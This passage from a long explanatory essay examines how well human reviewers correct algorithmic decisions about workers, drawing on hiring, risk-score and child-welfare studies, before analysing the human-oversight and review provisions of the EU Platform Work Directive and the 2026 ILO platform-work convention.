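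One group followed the advice much more than the other, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate the effect of experience from other factors. The JRC's participants were professionals, knew about the bias, and chose between candidates who really differed. The tie-breaking in the American study probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

### Recruiters at their ordinary work

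A field study from Denmark is more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has offered them an optional list of 100 candidates at the start of each search. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity and a lower number means women were selected at a lower rate than men.

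| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top picks, without human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' choices when they skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' own finds after checking the list | 0.88 |

Review corrected only part of the software's bias. The ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.65 among candidates they merely saw on the list to 0.74 among those whose details they opened and 0.79 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more deliberation makes the result fairer.

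Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. The company also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters were probably not simply balancing the numbers, although Kaya and Bogers suggest they may have been aiming for diversity. Perhaps they saw merits in the CVs that the software had underrated. They could also search the whole database if the list seemed poor, whereas Wilson's participants had five résumés and a time limit. Equal contact rates do not show whether the recruiters made the right decision about any particular person.

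### Earlier experiments and the child-welfare hotline

Some of the best-known earlier work concerned risk scores for courts and lenders. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, used risk scores for criminal defendants. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they argued that researchers should test people and algorithms together, because an accurate score does not guarantee a good decision.

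*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, summarises the experiments' main result: people who saw the algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on the same research, adds that the scores made participants more biased and more averse to risk. If reviewers of dismissals react the same way, a fraud score might make them less willing to give a worker the benefit of the doubt, even if they do not simply copy it. But the participants were members of the public working online, and no real defendant's liberty depended on their answers.

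In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions by experienced call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about whether to have a family investigated. From August 2016, software showed the workers a risk score from 1 to 20. In the highest-risk cases it marked an investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override this. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. The researchers recalculated those scores, which let them see what the workers had done when the software was wrong.

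Call workers ordered an investigation in 66 per cent of all cases with the mandatory label, and in 57 per cent of those where the correct score would not have produced the label. They could evidently tell wrong labels from correct ones to some extent, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

The call workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered investigations in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. After the visits, social workers accepted more than half of the families whose scores had been too low for services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. This suggests that the call workers had picked up real signs of danger.

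A worker facing dismissal needs protection from the opposite error, a score that makes her look worse than she is. The call workers corrected such scores much less consistently, and the effect was clear only among the highest scores. This may be specific to child protection, where missing a child in danger is the most feared mistake. But an employer's fraud team may also worry more about keeping a cheat than about dismissing an honest worker.

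De-Arteaga and colleagues could only study past decisions, so they could not test why the call workers did as well as they did, but they point to several likely reasons. The call workers heard the call itself and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data when the score had been calculated from wrong data. They had learned to judge cases before the software arrived. The score was only one consideration, and nobody expected them to follow it every time. Someone rating strangers online has no caller to listen to and no previous experience in the job. In this study, "wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from what the software would have calculated with the right data, and that corrected score could itself be a poor guide to a family's situation.

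### A thousand dismissal flags

Suppose an employer's software flags 1,000 workers for dismissal, and 100 of the flags are wrong. A reviewer checks every file and reverses 40 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the sound ones. She therefore corrects 40 errors, leaves 60, and reverses 45 sound flags. Her override rate is 8.5 per cent, or 85 of the 1,000 flags.

The employer might present this figure as proof that its reviewer is no rubber stamp. But very different reviewers could produce it:

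| Reviewer | Wrong flags reversed (of 100) | Sound flags reversed (of 900) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 40 | 45 | 8.5% |
| Someone who reverses files at random | 8.5 on average | 76.5 on average | 8.5% |
| An expert who reverses only wrong flags | 85 | 0 | 8.5% |

In general, if *p* is the share of flags that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong flags that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of sound flags that she reverses, then

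override rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

In the example, the total is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085. The employer observes only this total, so it cannot work out *h*, the number that matters most to a wrongly flagged worker, unless it also knows *p* and *f*.

A low rate is no easier to interpret. If the reviewer reverses only 1 per cent of the flags, she has made 10 reversals and corrected at most 10 of the 100 errors. That would be a serious failure, but nobody could recognise it without knowing that there were 100 errors. If the software had made only 10 errors, a reviewer who corrected every one could have the same rate. A target for the override rate would not help either, since a reviewer could meet it by reversing files at random.

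*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the machine. Agreeing with a correct recommendation is not a bias, so readers also need the accuracy results, which the paper reported separately.

Even if we knew every error, we could not tell from that alone whether the reviewer in the example is doing well. After her review, 915 workers lose their jobs, about one in 15 of them wrongly. She saves another 85, 40 of whom were victims of a mistake. Whether those 40 corrections justify the 45 unnecessary reversals depends on how much worse it is to dismiss someone wrongly than to keep someone the employer had grounds to dismiss.

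### Planted cases and blind second reviews

The employer could measure *h* directly by adding files with known answers to the reviewer's queue, some flagged wrongly and others correctly, without telling her which files are tests. Wilson and colleagues did something similar with their unqualified candidate, and the fault in Allegheny County had much the same effect by accident.

Such a test needs a fair number of files. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. The errors also have to vary in size. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A reviewer who corrects many small errors but misses the large ones could still have a respectable average.

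Planted files are good at showing whether reviewers read what is in front of them, but weaker at showing whether they go and find out what is missing. A false flag caused by a broken scanner may look exactly like a correct one until someone calls the worker. In a planted file the worker is invented, so reviewers have nobody to call unless the employer arranges for someone to play the part.

In a blind second review, the employer gives a random sample of real, finished cases to another reviewer, who sees the evidence but not the software's score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include flags that the first reviewer upheld, because the uncorrected errors are among them.

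In the example, a random sample of 100 upheld flags would contain only six or seven errors, so a small sample could easily mislead. The second reviewer also makes mistakes. If she checked all 915 upheld flags and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the sound ones, she would object to about 43 workers whose flags were correct. Someone would then have to investigate the disagreements, preferably after hearing from the worker. Even when two reviewers agree, they may have made the same mistake if they read the same incomplete file.

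Despite these difficulties, a court would learn far more from either method than from an employer's assurance that a human checks every case. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, similarly treats human review as one more control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evidence.

### Information the score does not contain

The studies point fairly consistently to the conditions a reviewer needs, though no experiment has shown exactly how much each contributes to a good dismissal review. The first is evidence beyond the score, which the call workers in Allegheny County had. *Man and machine* describes a similar result from research on judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. When researchers added case details such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances to their model, it got better at predicting these judges' decisions,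 but not those of the less successful judges. The better judges seem to have used information that the others neglected.

In a workplace, much of this information has to come from the worker. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse work, describes managers as "context probers" who play a large role in dealing with discrepancies in the algorithm's evaluations. The drawback is that workers who have learned how the system behaves may find the manager the only unpredictable part of it.

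Explaining the score is a less reliable remedy. The JRC's participants could see how much gender and nationality had contributed to each grade, but the bias still affected their choices. Allegheny County's software gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have revealed the fault but might also have stopped call workers from opening the original records. The parole experiment found that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer, so the content of the explanation probably matters.

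An explanation seems most useful when it helps the reviewer check the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software for reviewing debt claims in which the defendant has not responded. The software gave reviewers citations for each legal requirement, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and reviewers spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62 per cent. A reviewer can look up facts like these in a document, but a citation is less help in judging whether a worker deserved her rating.

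### Time to disagree

Reviewing the 1,000 files would take one person about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks, at ten minutes each, but less than one week at two minutes each. An employer that plans for two minutes per file makes it very unlikely that the reviewer will phone anyone.

The evidence that more time helps reviewers catch mistakes is suggestive but indirect. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes, to match real résumé screening, and did not test whether more time would have helped them resist the biased advice. Earlier studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on software. At Jobindex, closer attention was associated with fairer choices, but the recruiters themselves decided which candidates to look at closely.

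The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If approving a dismissal takes one click but reversing it takes a form and a written justification, the design encourages reviewers to approve. An employer could ask for written reasons in both cases.

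Another remedy is to have reviewers make a judgment before they see the machine's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) recorded participants' first choices before showing them the AI's recommendation. This makes the machine's influence easy to measure, because any change of mind is visible. Without a first choice, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the machine was persuaded by it or already held the same view.

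It is less certain that this order leads to better decisions. At Jobindex, recruiters' selections were most balanced when they ran their own searches after looking at the software's list, although this was not a randomised comparison. In dismissal cases, unlike in hiring, a reviewer who cannot see the score still knows that the software flagged the worker, because she was given the file. Mixing in files of workers whom the software did not flag would remove that clue, but reviewers would have more files to read.

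### Skill, and how to keep it

Hiring experience does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis, having hired people before did not significantly change how participants responded to biased advice. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI system, and benefited more from a poorer one. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The result suggests that as software makes fewer errors, reviewers may be less likely to notice those that remain.

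The call workers' experience differed because they had practised making the decision without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started after the software was introduced would do as well. An employer could have new reviewers judge complete files without a score, and give all other reviewers regular practice at doing the same.

General training in bias has weaker support. Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before they read the résumés. This test, which many employers use in training, uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and social status. These participants were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. But the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, and the study measured only choices made directly after the test.

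Training on the software's own mistakes seems more relevant to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of law and practice, recommends that reviewers train with cases known to be wrong. A reviewer who has seen what a faulty scanner does to a performance score has some idea of what to look for. The professionals in the JRC's study similarly wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

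### Authority, and a job worth doing

The call workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. So requiring approval does not necessarily prevent reviewers from disagreeing with the machine, provided that supervisors are willing to give it. Performance targets can also pressure reviewers not to override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that when an employer measures how many cases a reviewer completes, overriding should not harm the reviewer's career. Without that protection, a reviewer with full formal powers could hurt her own rating by using them.

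Prejudice can also affect how reviewers use their discretion. *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. The JRC's participants likewise let their own preferences influence their choices, with or without the software. An employer therefore needs to count overrides and also check whether they favour some groups of workers more often than others.

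Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify the ways human involvement can fail. They treat too little time and too little power as faults of the process, and inadequate training as a fault in how the person and the machine fit together. They attribute only some failures, such as fatigue or a lack of courage, to the reviewer. They warn that the human may take the blame while the faulty system stays in use. It would be unfair to blame the reviewer for the 60 errors she missed if the employer had given her two minutes per file and no telephone number.

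Checking a machine's decisions can wear reviewers down. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had marked, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. This may be sensible for marking tests, but a worker who has been dismissed still needs someone to read her file, even if her case does not look borderline.

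*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their comments made any difference. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, and they valued a feature for sharing cases with one another. But no change to the interface removed their doubts about whether their work mattered. The researchers attributed these doubts to a fault in the oversight arrangement, which gave the tutors no way to see how their interventions affected the system or the students. The study was small and focused more on the tutors' experience of the work than on how many errors they caught. A reviewer of dismissals might have similar doubts if she reinstated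 a worker and the software flagged him again the next month because of the same broken scanner.

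## The EU Platform Work Directive: a protected reviewer appointed by the platform

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a platform to correct any automated decision that infringes a worker's rights. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or ceasing to use it. Otherwise, a reinstated worker could be suspended again because of the same software fault. The directive also protects the people who oversee these systems from dismissal, so that they can override a decision without risking their own jobs. But the platform appoints them, and the directive does not require them to be independent of it.

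An EU directive requires each member state to achieve a result through its own legislation, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. The Platform Work Directive covers platform work done in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Most of its rules on algorithmic management apply to the self-employed as well as to employees, which matters because platforms typically treat the people who work through them as freelancers. The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries complied by the deadline"; Haász, 2026).

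The directive also covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies to systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, so a platform cannot avoid it by having a person make the final decision. Under the directive, even the Amsterdam driver whom Uber had interviewed would have a right to an explanation, since fraud software had supported the decision.

### A courier's suspended account

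Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier for fraud because her phone shows her two kilometres from the restaurants where she says she collected orders. She did collect them, but her faulty phone reported the wrong location.

Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, and any other decision of equivalent detriment. It makes no exception for urgent cases or short suspensions. Uber responded to the Dutch fine by saying that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but that would be no defence under this article. A platform that wants to block stolen accounts at night needs someone on duty to make the decision.

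The platform must give the courier a written statement of its reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can compare these reasons with the platform's grounds for suspending accounts, which Article 9 requires it to tell her by her first working day. By then it must also tell her the main parameters its systems use and how much each one counts.

She can also ask for a spoken or written explanation and discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. She can mention the phone then, but the decision has already been made. The directive does not require anyone to hear her beforehand, although an interview had been an important factor in Amsterdam. The contact person must have the competence, training and authority "necessary to exercise that function". Since the function is to discuss and clarify, a platform could argue that its contact person does not need the power to change anything.

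A suspended worker who wants the decision changed has to request a review, and the directive sets no deadline for the request. The platform then has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A reasoned refusal meets this duty. She stays suspended during the review because no clause puts the decision on hold.

The platform has to correct the suspension only if it infringes her rights. If her faulty phone produced inaccurate data, she has a good argument, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. If the data were right and the platform simply had a harsh rule about detours, her case would be harder, because she would need a right under her contract, employment law or discrimination law. Adams-Prassl and colleagues proposed a duty to correct that would also cover erroneous facts or reasons.

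If correction is impossible, the platform owes her adequate compensation. But a platform can nearly always reopen an account, so this clause would not clearly entitle her to compensation for the work she lost while she waited. For that she would probably rely on national law or on Article 18, which provides for compensation when a platform infringes the directive itself.

Mistaken suspensions may be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, where both authors work. Nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures come from American workers' own reports, so they give only a rough idea of what European reviewers will find.

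Decisions short of suspension carry weaker safeguards. If the platform refuses to pay the courier for an order, it must give her written reasons, but a human must take the decision only if the harm is equivalent to a suspension. If the software offers her fewer orders and this affects her significantly, she can ask for an explanation and a review. She gets written reasons without asking only if the decision concerns the "essential aspects" of her contract. Foodinho's system of booking shifts by score could fall under either the stronger or the weaker safeguards. A rider who gets almost no shifts is hardly better off than one whose account the platform has suspended, but courts will have to decide how large a loss of shifts is equivalent to a suspension.

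### Taking a decision and reviewing one

The duty to have a human take a decision differs from the duty to have a human review it mainly in who bears the consequences when nobody acts. If the platform's fraud team is short of staff for a week, a courier can keep working under the first duty, because no suspension can lawfully begin until a person decides on it. Under a duty to review, she would already be suspended, without income until someone reached her file.

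This advantage shrinks if a person can take the decision with one click. The directive doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision, and Article 10(5) doesn't use the word "meaningful". Uber's two-person rule would satisfy the wording, so a court applying the directive will probably have to ask, as the Amsterdam court did, how the staff influenced the result.

The courier would be better able than the Amsterdam drivers to find out what happened. Under Article 21, courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, which the court can protect. But a platform can only disclose records that exist. The directive does not expressly require it to record who took a decision, how long they took or what they looked at, and the written reasons need not name anyone.

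Article 11 of the directive is titled "Human review", but its second paragraph gives a courier the right to ask "the digital labour platform" for a review and a reply, without mentioning a person. A platform that let software reconsider the decision and write the reply would be ignoring that title and the directive's stated purpose of promoting human oversight. The courier would have a strong case on those grounds, but the paragraph itself does not settle whether a person must conduct the review.

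### Staff who can override without losing their jobs

Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems effectively and evaluate the effects on workers. These people must have the competence, training and authority for the task, expressly including authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing this work.

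The directive gives no figure for "sufficient" staff, but a regulator could calculate one from the number of cases and the time a proper check takes, including a phone call to the courier.

Even a reviewer with the competence and authority to override decisions can face pressure not to, and protection from dismissal addresses this pressure. An employee who often reinstates couriers makes work for colleagues and, when he is wrong, lets a fraud continue. His manager may notice these problems sooner than the harm from a wrongful suspension, which falls on the courier. The ban on "other adverse treatment" may cover a smaller bonus or a poor appraisal after too many overrides, though a court would have to confirm this.

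The rule protects people whom the platform has charged with "the function of oversight and evaluation". That clearly includes an overseer who studies how the software treats thousands of couriers, but it may not include the employee who answers one courier's request for a review. Article 11 repeats the requirements of competence, training and authority for contact persons but leaves out the protection, and it does not mention reviewers. Overriding a decision is probably best read as part of oversight, so that anyone with the power to override is protected. Otherwise a platform could assign overrides to unprotected staff and keep the protection for people who write reports. National legislators could remove the doubt by naming reviewers among the people protected.

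A reviewer may also find it hard to prove why he was dismissed. If a courier can point to facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights, Article 23 generally makes the platform prove that it had another reason. But that article covers people who perform platform work, and apparently not an office employee who checks the platform's decisions. Unless national law helps him, he has to prove that he was dismissed for overriding them.

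The GDPR already offered a stronger model. Under Article 38, a company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer, who monitors its compliance from inside, for doing the job. It also may not instruct the officer how to do the job or assign other duties that create a conflict of interests. Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive includes only the protection against dismissal and penalties. A platform could not punish its overseer for reinstating couriers, but it could order the overseer in advance to treat a particular fraud signal as conclusive, unless a court found that the order took away the overseer's authority to override automated decisions.

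### The platform chooses who reviews

The directive does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision. The employee who suspended the courier could also be her contact person and then review his own decision. He would already have formed a view, and reinstating her would mean admitting a mistake to the managers who appointed him. The directive mentions impartiality only in Article 18, which requires member states to provide "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution", and sets no such standard for the platform's own review.

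There is a reasonable case for leaving the review with the platform. Its staff have the delivery records, can reopen an account the same day and must reply within two weeks, while a court may need months. The dispute over the faulty phone requires a competent and attentive reviewer, and independence would add little. But if the courier objected to the platform's fraud rule itself, she would need a reviewer from outside the company, because the platform's own reviewer would be judging a policy that his employer chose and profits from.

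Data protection authorities will enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as they concern data protection. They can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for serious breaches of the GDPR. A regulator can examine how a platform's reviews work in general, but it is less likely to get an individual courier back to work within days.

Appointing a reviewer is more complicated when the courier works for a subcontractor. *The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide for unions published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), gives the example of someone who is employed by an intermediary and wants a human review. The platform runs the software, so it would have to conduct the review, but it has no contract with the courier. Wray concludes that the two companies would have to share responsibility. Article 3 entitles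 such couriers to the same level of protection as those with a direct contract. According to the guide, the Commission interprets this as equal protection in every respect and does not consider access to the courts enough. In practice, someone still has to make sure that the subcontractor gives shifts to a courier whom the platform has reinstated.

### A correction due before the reply

The directive contains two deadlines of two weeks, and they start on different days. The platform must reply within two weeks of receiving the request for a review. But it must correct an infringing decision "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision", and the decision in that sentence appears to be the original suspension. If day 0 is the day on which the platform decides to suspend the courier, the deadlines fall as follows:

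| She asks for a review on | Reply due by | Correction due by |
|---|---|---|
| day 0 | day 14 | day 14 |
| day 5 | day 19 | day 14 |
| day 14 | day 28 | day 14 |
| day 30 | day 44 | day 14 |

The dates match only if the worker asks for a review on the day of the decision. If she waits a month, the deadline for correction will have passed before the platform knows that she objects.

Read literally, the rule requires platforms to find their own mistakes within two weeks, even if no one complains. This is demanding but not absurd, because a person has just made the decision and the platform has had to write down its reasons. The literal reading also favours the courier, who could treat any later correction as a further breach and claim her lost income.

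Platforms are more likely to argue that "the decision" means the outcome of the review, so the two weeks begin when they accept that they were wrong. That would put the steps in a sensible order, but the same paragraph begins by referring to "the decision referred to in paragraph 1", which is the decision about the courier's account. The platforms' reading would also allow up to four weeks between her request and her reinstatement, limited only by the duty to act without delay.

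National legislators can avoid the dispute by keeping the early deadline and requiring the platform to reinstate the courier as soon as a review finds an infringement, however late she asked for the review. Starting the two weeks from the reply in every case would be simpler, but it might give workers less than the minimum the directive guarantees.

### What representatives can do

At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions that their systems make or support affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. They must do so "with the involvement of workers' representatives" and send those representatives the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future. The directive does not specify how much influence the representatives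 must have, and it gives them no veto and no vote on the platform's conclusions.

Representatives may also request a review for an individual courier, where national law or practice allows it. A union that handles many such requests could notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single case, such as one phone model repeatedly reporting the wrong location, and raise it in the next evaluation. Even when a representative acts for the courier, the person who reviews the decision still works for the platform.

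Representatives of the self-employed have fewer powers. Article 15 lists the rights they share with workers' representatives, and allows them to use those rights only for the protection of personal data.

| Power | Representatives of employees | Representatives of the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the evaluation | yes | no |
| Receiving its results | yes | yes, on data protection |
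| Requesting a review for a courier | yes | yes, on data protection |
| Consultation on new systems or major changes | yes | no |

Under the restriction to data protection, a representative in a review could object that the phone's location was wrong, but the platform might refuse to discuss with them whether its rule on detours was fair. Some self-employed people may have no recognised representative, because the directive leaves recognition to national law. Wray cites the labour law researchers Nicola Countouris and Silvia Rainone, who argue that excluding people from collective bargaining because of their contractual status conflicts with several international treaties.

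Some self-employed people also have no right to the review itself. Article 11 does not apply to "business users", a term from a 2019 EU regulation for people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in the course of their trade. A self-employed driver who contracts directly with passengers through an app might well be one. That regulation gives business users a right to reasons for a suspension and, except on small platforms, an internal complaints procedure. Article 10 does apply to business users, so a human must still make any decision to suspend them.

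A courier's employment status therefore affects who can help her challenge the software's decisions. Article 5 makes employee status easier to establish. Where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

### Four states on time

Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, according to Stawiska's (2026) article for the news site EUobserver, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Haász names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had already met parts of the directive. The French labour minister had announced that France would be late. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

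Governments can be fined for such delays, as Germany was in 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €34 million for implementing a whistleblower directive late. On the day of the Platform Work Directive's deadline, Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

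A courier generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform until her state writes it into national law. For example, she cannot rely on Article 10(5) alone to make the platform cancel a suspension that no human decided on. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she keeps her rights under the GDPR. She might also be able to claim damages from the state for its delay.

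Lithuania's parliament approved its package by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, the day before the directive's 2 December deadline for national rules to be in force. According to parliament's announcement, which the news agency ELTA carried as *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, platforms will have to ensure "proper" human oversight of automated decisions. On its own, the word "proper" adds nothing to the competence, training and authority that the directive already lists. Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the parliament's human rights committee, nevertheless described the package as going slightly beyond the minimum. The headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio* ("From January") dates the changes from the new year, which is after the directive's deadline.

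Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said platforms' systems could cut workers' pay or limit their access to work without giving them a good way to ask for reasons or object. But he said Estonia was adopting the directive in its minimal form to protect the freedom of enterprise, as Tähismaa (2026) reported in *Valitsus* when the government approved the bill in August. A law that does only what the directive requires lets the platform appoint the reviewer, who can be the same person who made the original decision. A state that wants an independent reviewer has to add that requirement itself, which Article 26 permits if it is more favourable to platform workers.

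### What unions and platforms want

Bolt and Wolt, two large platforms in Estonia, thought they could carry on working as before under the bill, according to *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. After parliament passed the law, the employment lawyer Maria-Helena Rahumets took a more hopeful view, summarized in the headline of Logistikauudised's *Tööõiguse ekspert* (2026) as a reduction in the power of algorithms over couriers and drivers.

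These views are compatible if the platforms already have staff who approve suspensions, because the law would then mainly add paperwork for the platforms and give couriers more information. Whether the law reduces the software's power depends on how often those staff disagree with the software, and that can't be determined from what the platforms or the lawyer expect.

Uber has concentrated on employment status. When EU governments agreed on the directive, the company called for national laws that protect platform workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer", according to the Luxembourg news site Delano. Many drivers may prefer to be self-employed, but under Article 15 that status also excludes their representatives from the evaluation of Uber's software and from consultations about changing it.

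Unions accuse the platforms of trying to weaken the directive country by country. In her foreword to the ETUC's guide, Tea Jarc, a senior ETUC official, writes of "intense lobbying pressure" and of platforms that refuse to deal constructively with unions. The guide warns that a badly drafted national law could leave workers worse off than if there were no special law. It is a campaigning document, but the dispute in Finland is an example of what the unions mean.

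The Finnish service union PAM complained in August that the government seemed to want to meet the directive's requirements so narrowly that nothing would really change. Its chair, Annika Rönni-Sällinen, thought the draft protected platforms rather than workers, according to Demokraatti's *PAM kritisoi lakiluonnosta* (2026). Demokraatti's *Wolttikuskien oikeusturvaa parantava laki lausunnoille* (2026) reports that two union confederations, SAK and STTK, had already filed a joint dissent from the proposal. The government sent its bill to parliament on 5 November. As with Uber, the argument was mostly about who counts as an employee and much less about who should review a suspension.

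The ETUC's guide makes more specific demands on algorithmic management. Under the directive, workers' representatives who are consulted about a new system may bring in an expert of their choice if they need one. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert, provided that the cost is proportionate. Wray wants this right to cover all the directive's rules on algorithmic management. A union that requests a review could then have its own expert examine the fraud score instead of relying on the platform's account of it.

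Wray also urges governments to extend these rights to all workers. The directive covers only platform work, so a warehouse employee whom software marks for dismissal has none of them, even if her employer scores her much as an app scores its couriers. The Commission could extend the rights to other workers in its planned Quality Jobs Act.

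## The 2026 ILO convention and the attempt to cover every workplace

The Platform Work Directive covers only platform work in the EU. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the ILO's yearly meeting, adopted Convention No. 193, which also concerns platform work but is not limited to the EU. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. The World Bank estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million app-based gig workers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*.

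The convention leaves the second limit in place, so it does not help a warehouse employee whom software marks for dismissal. The EU measures relevant to her are an AI law, whose main duties for employers have not started to apply, and a planned Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission had not proposed by the end of November 2026.

### What a platform worker can ask for

Three articles of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deal directly with software. Article 13 requires a platform to tell workers before they start, and to tell their representatives, that it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions about it. The platform must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions or access to work.

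Article 14 requires states to ensure "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights such as collective bargaining and freedom from discrimination. In the fullest commentary so far, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) calls this "decent work by design", meaning that platforms should build labour rights into a system from the start, as they should with privacy under data protection law. That is a reasonable reading of the article's aim, but the text doesn't prescribe any procedure for achieving it.

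Article 15 gives workers two rights, both "on request, and without unreasonable delay". They can get a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also get "a review of decisions, as appropriate", if a decision withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in providing both.

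If a driver suddenly gets far fewer trips, De Stefano thinks the explanation should tell her whether her ratings, cancellations, location or a fraud indicator played a part. But a loss of trips is not on the list of decisions she can have reviewed. De Stefano would cover some cases by reading "suspension", in the convention's separate ban on unlawful deactivations, to include hidden downgrading of an account. If courts do not accept that reading, or do not extend it to reviews, the driver can learn why her income fell but cannot have the decision reviewed.

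A platform might also avoid Article 15 by involving a person before the decision is made. The article applies where decisions "are generated by" an automated system, whereas the EU directive covers systems that take or support decisions. If two employees confirm every fraud flag, the platform could argue that the employees generated the decision, much as Uber did in Amsterdam. The convention does not define "generated by", so national law will have to settle how much the employees must contribute for the decision to count as theirs.

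### How "human review" became "appropriate human involvement"

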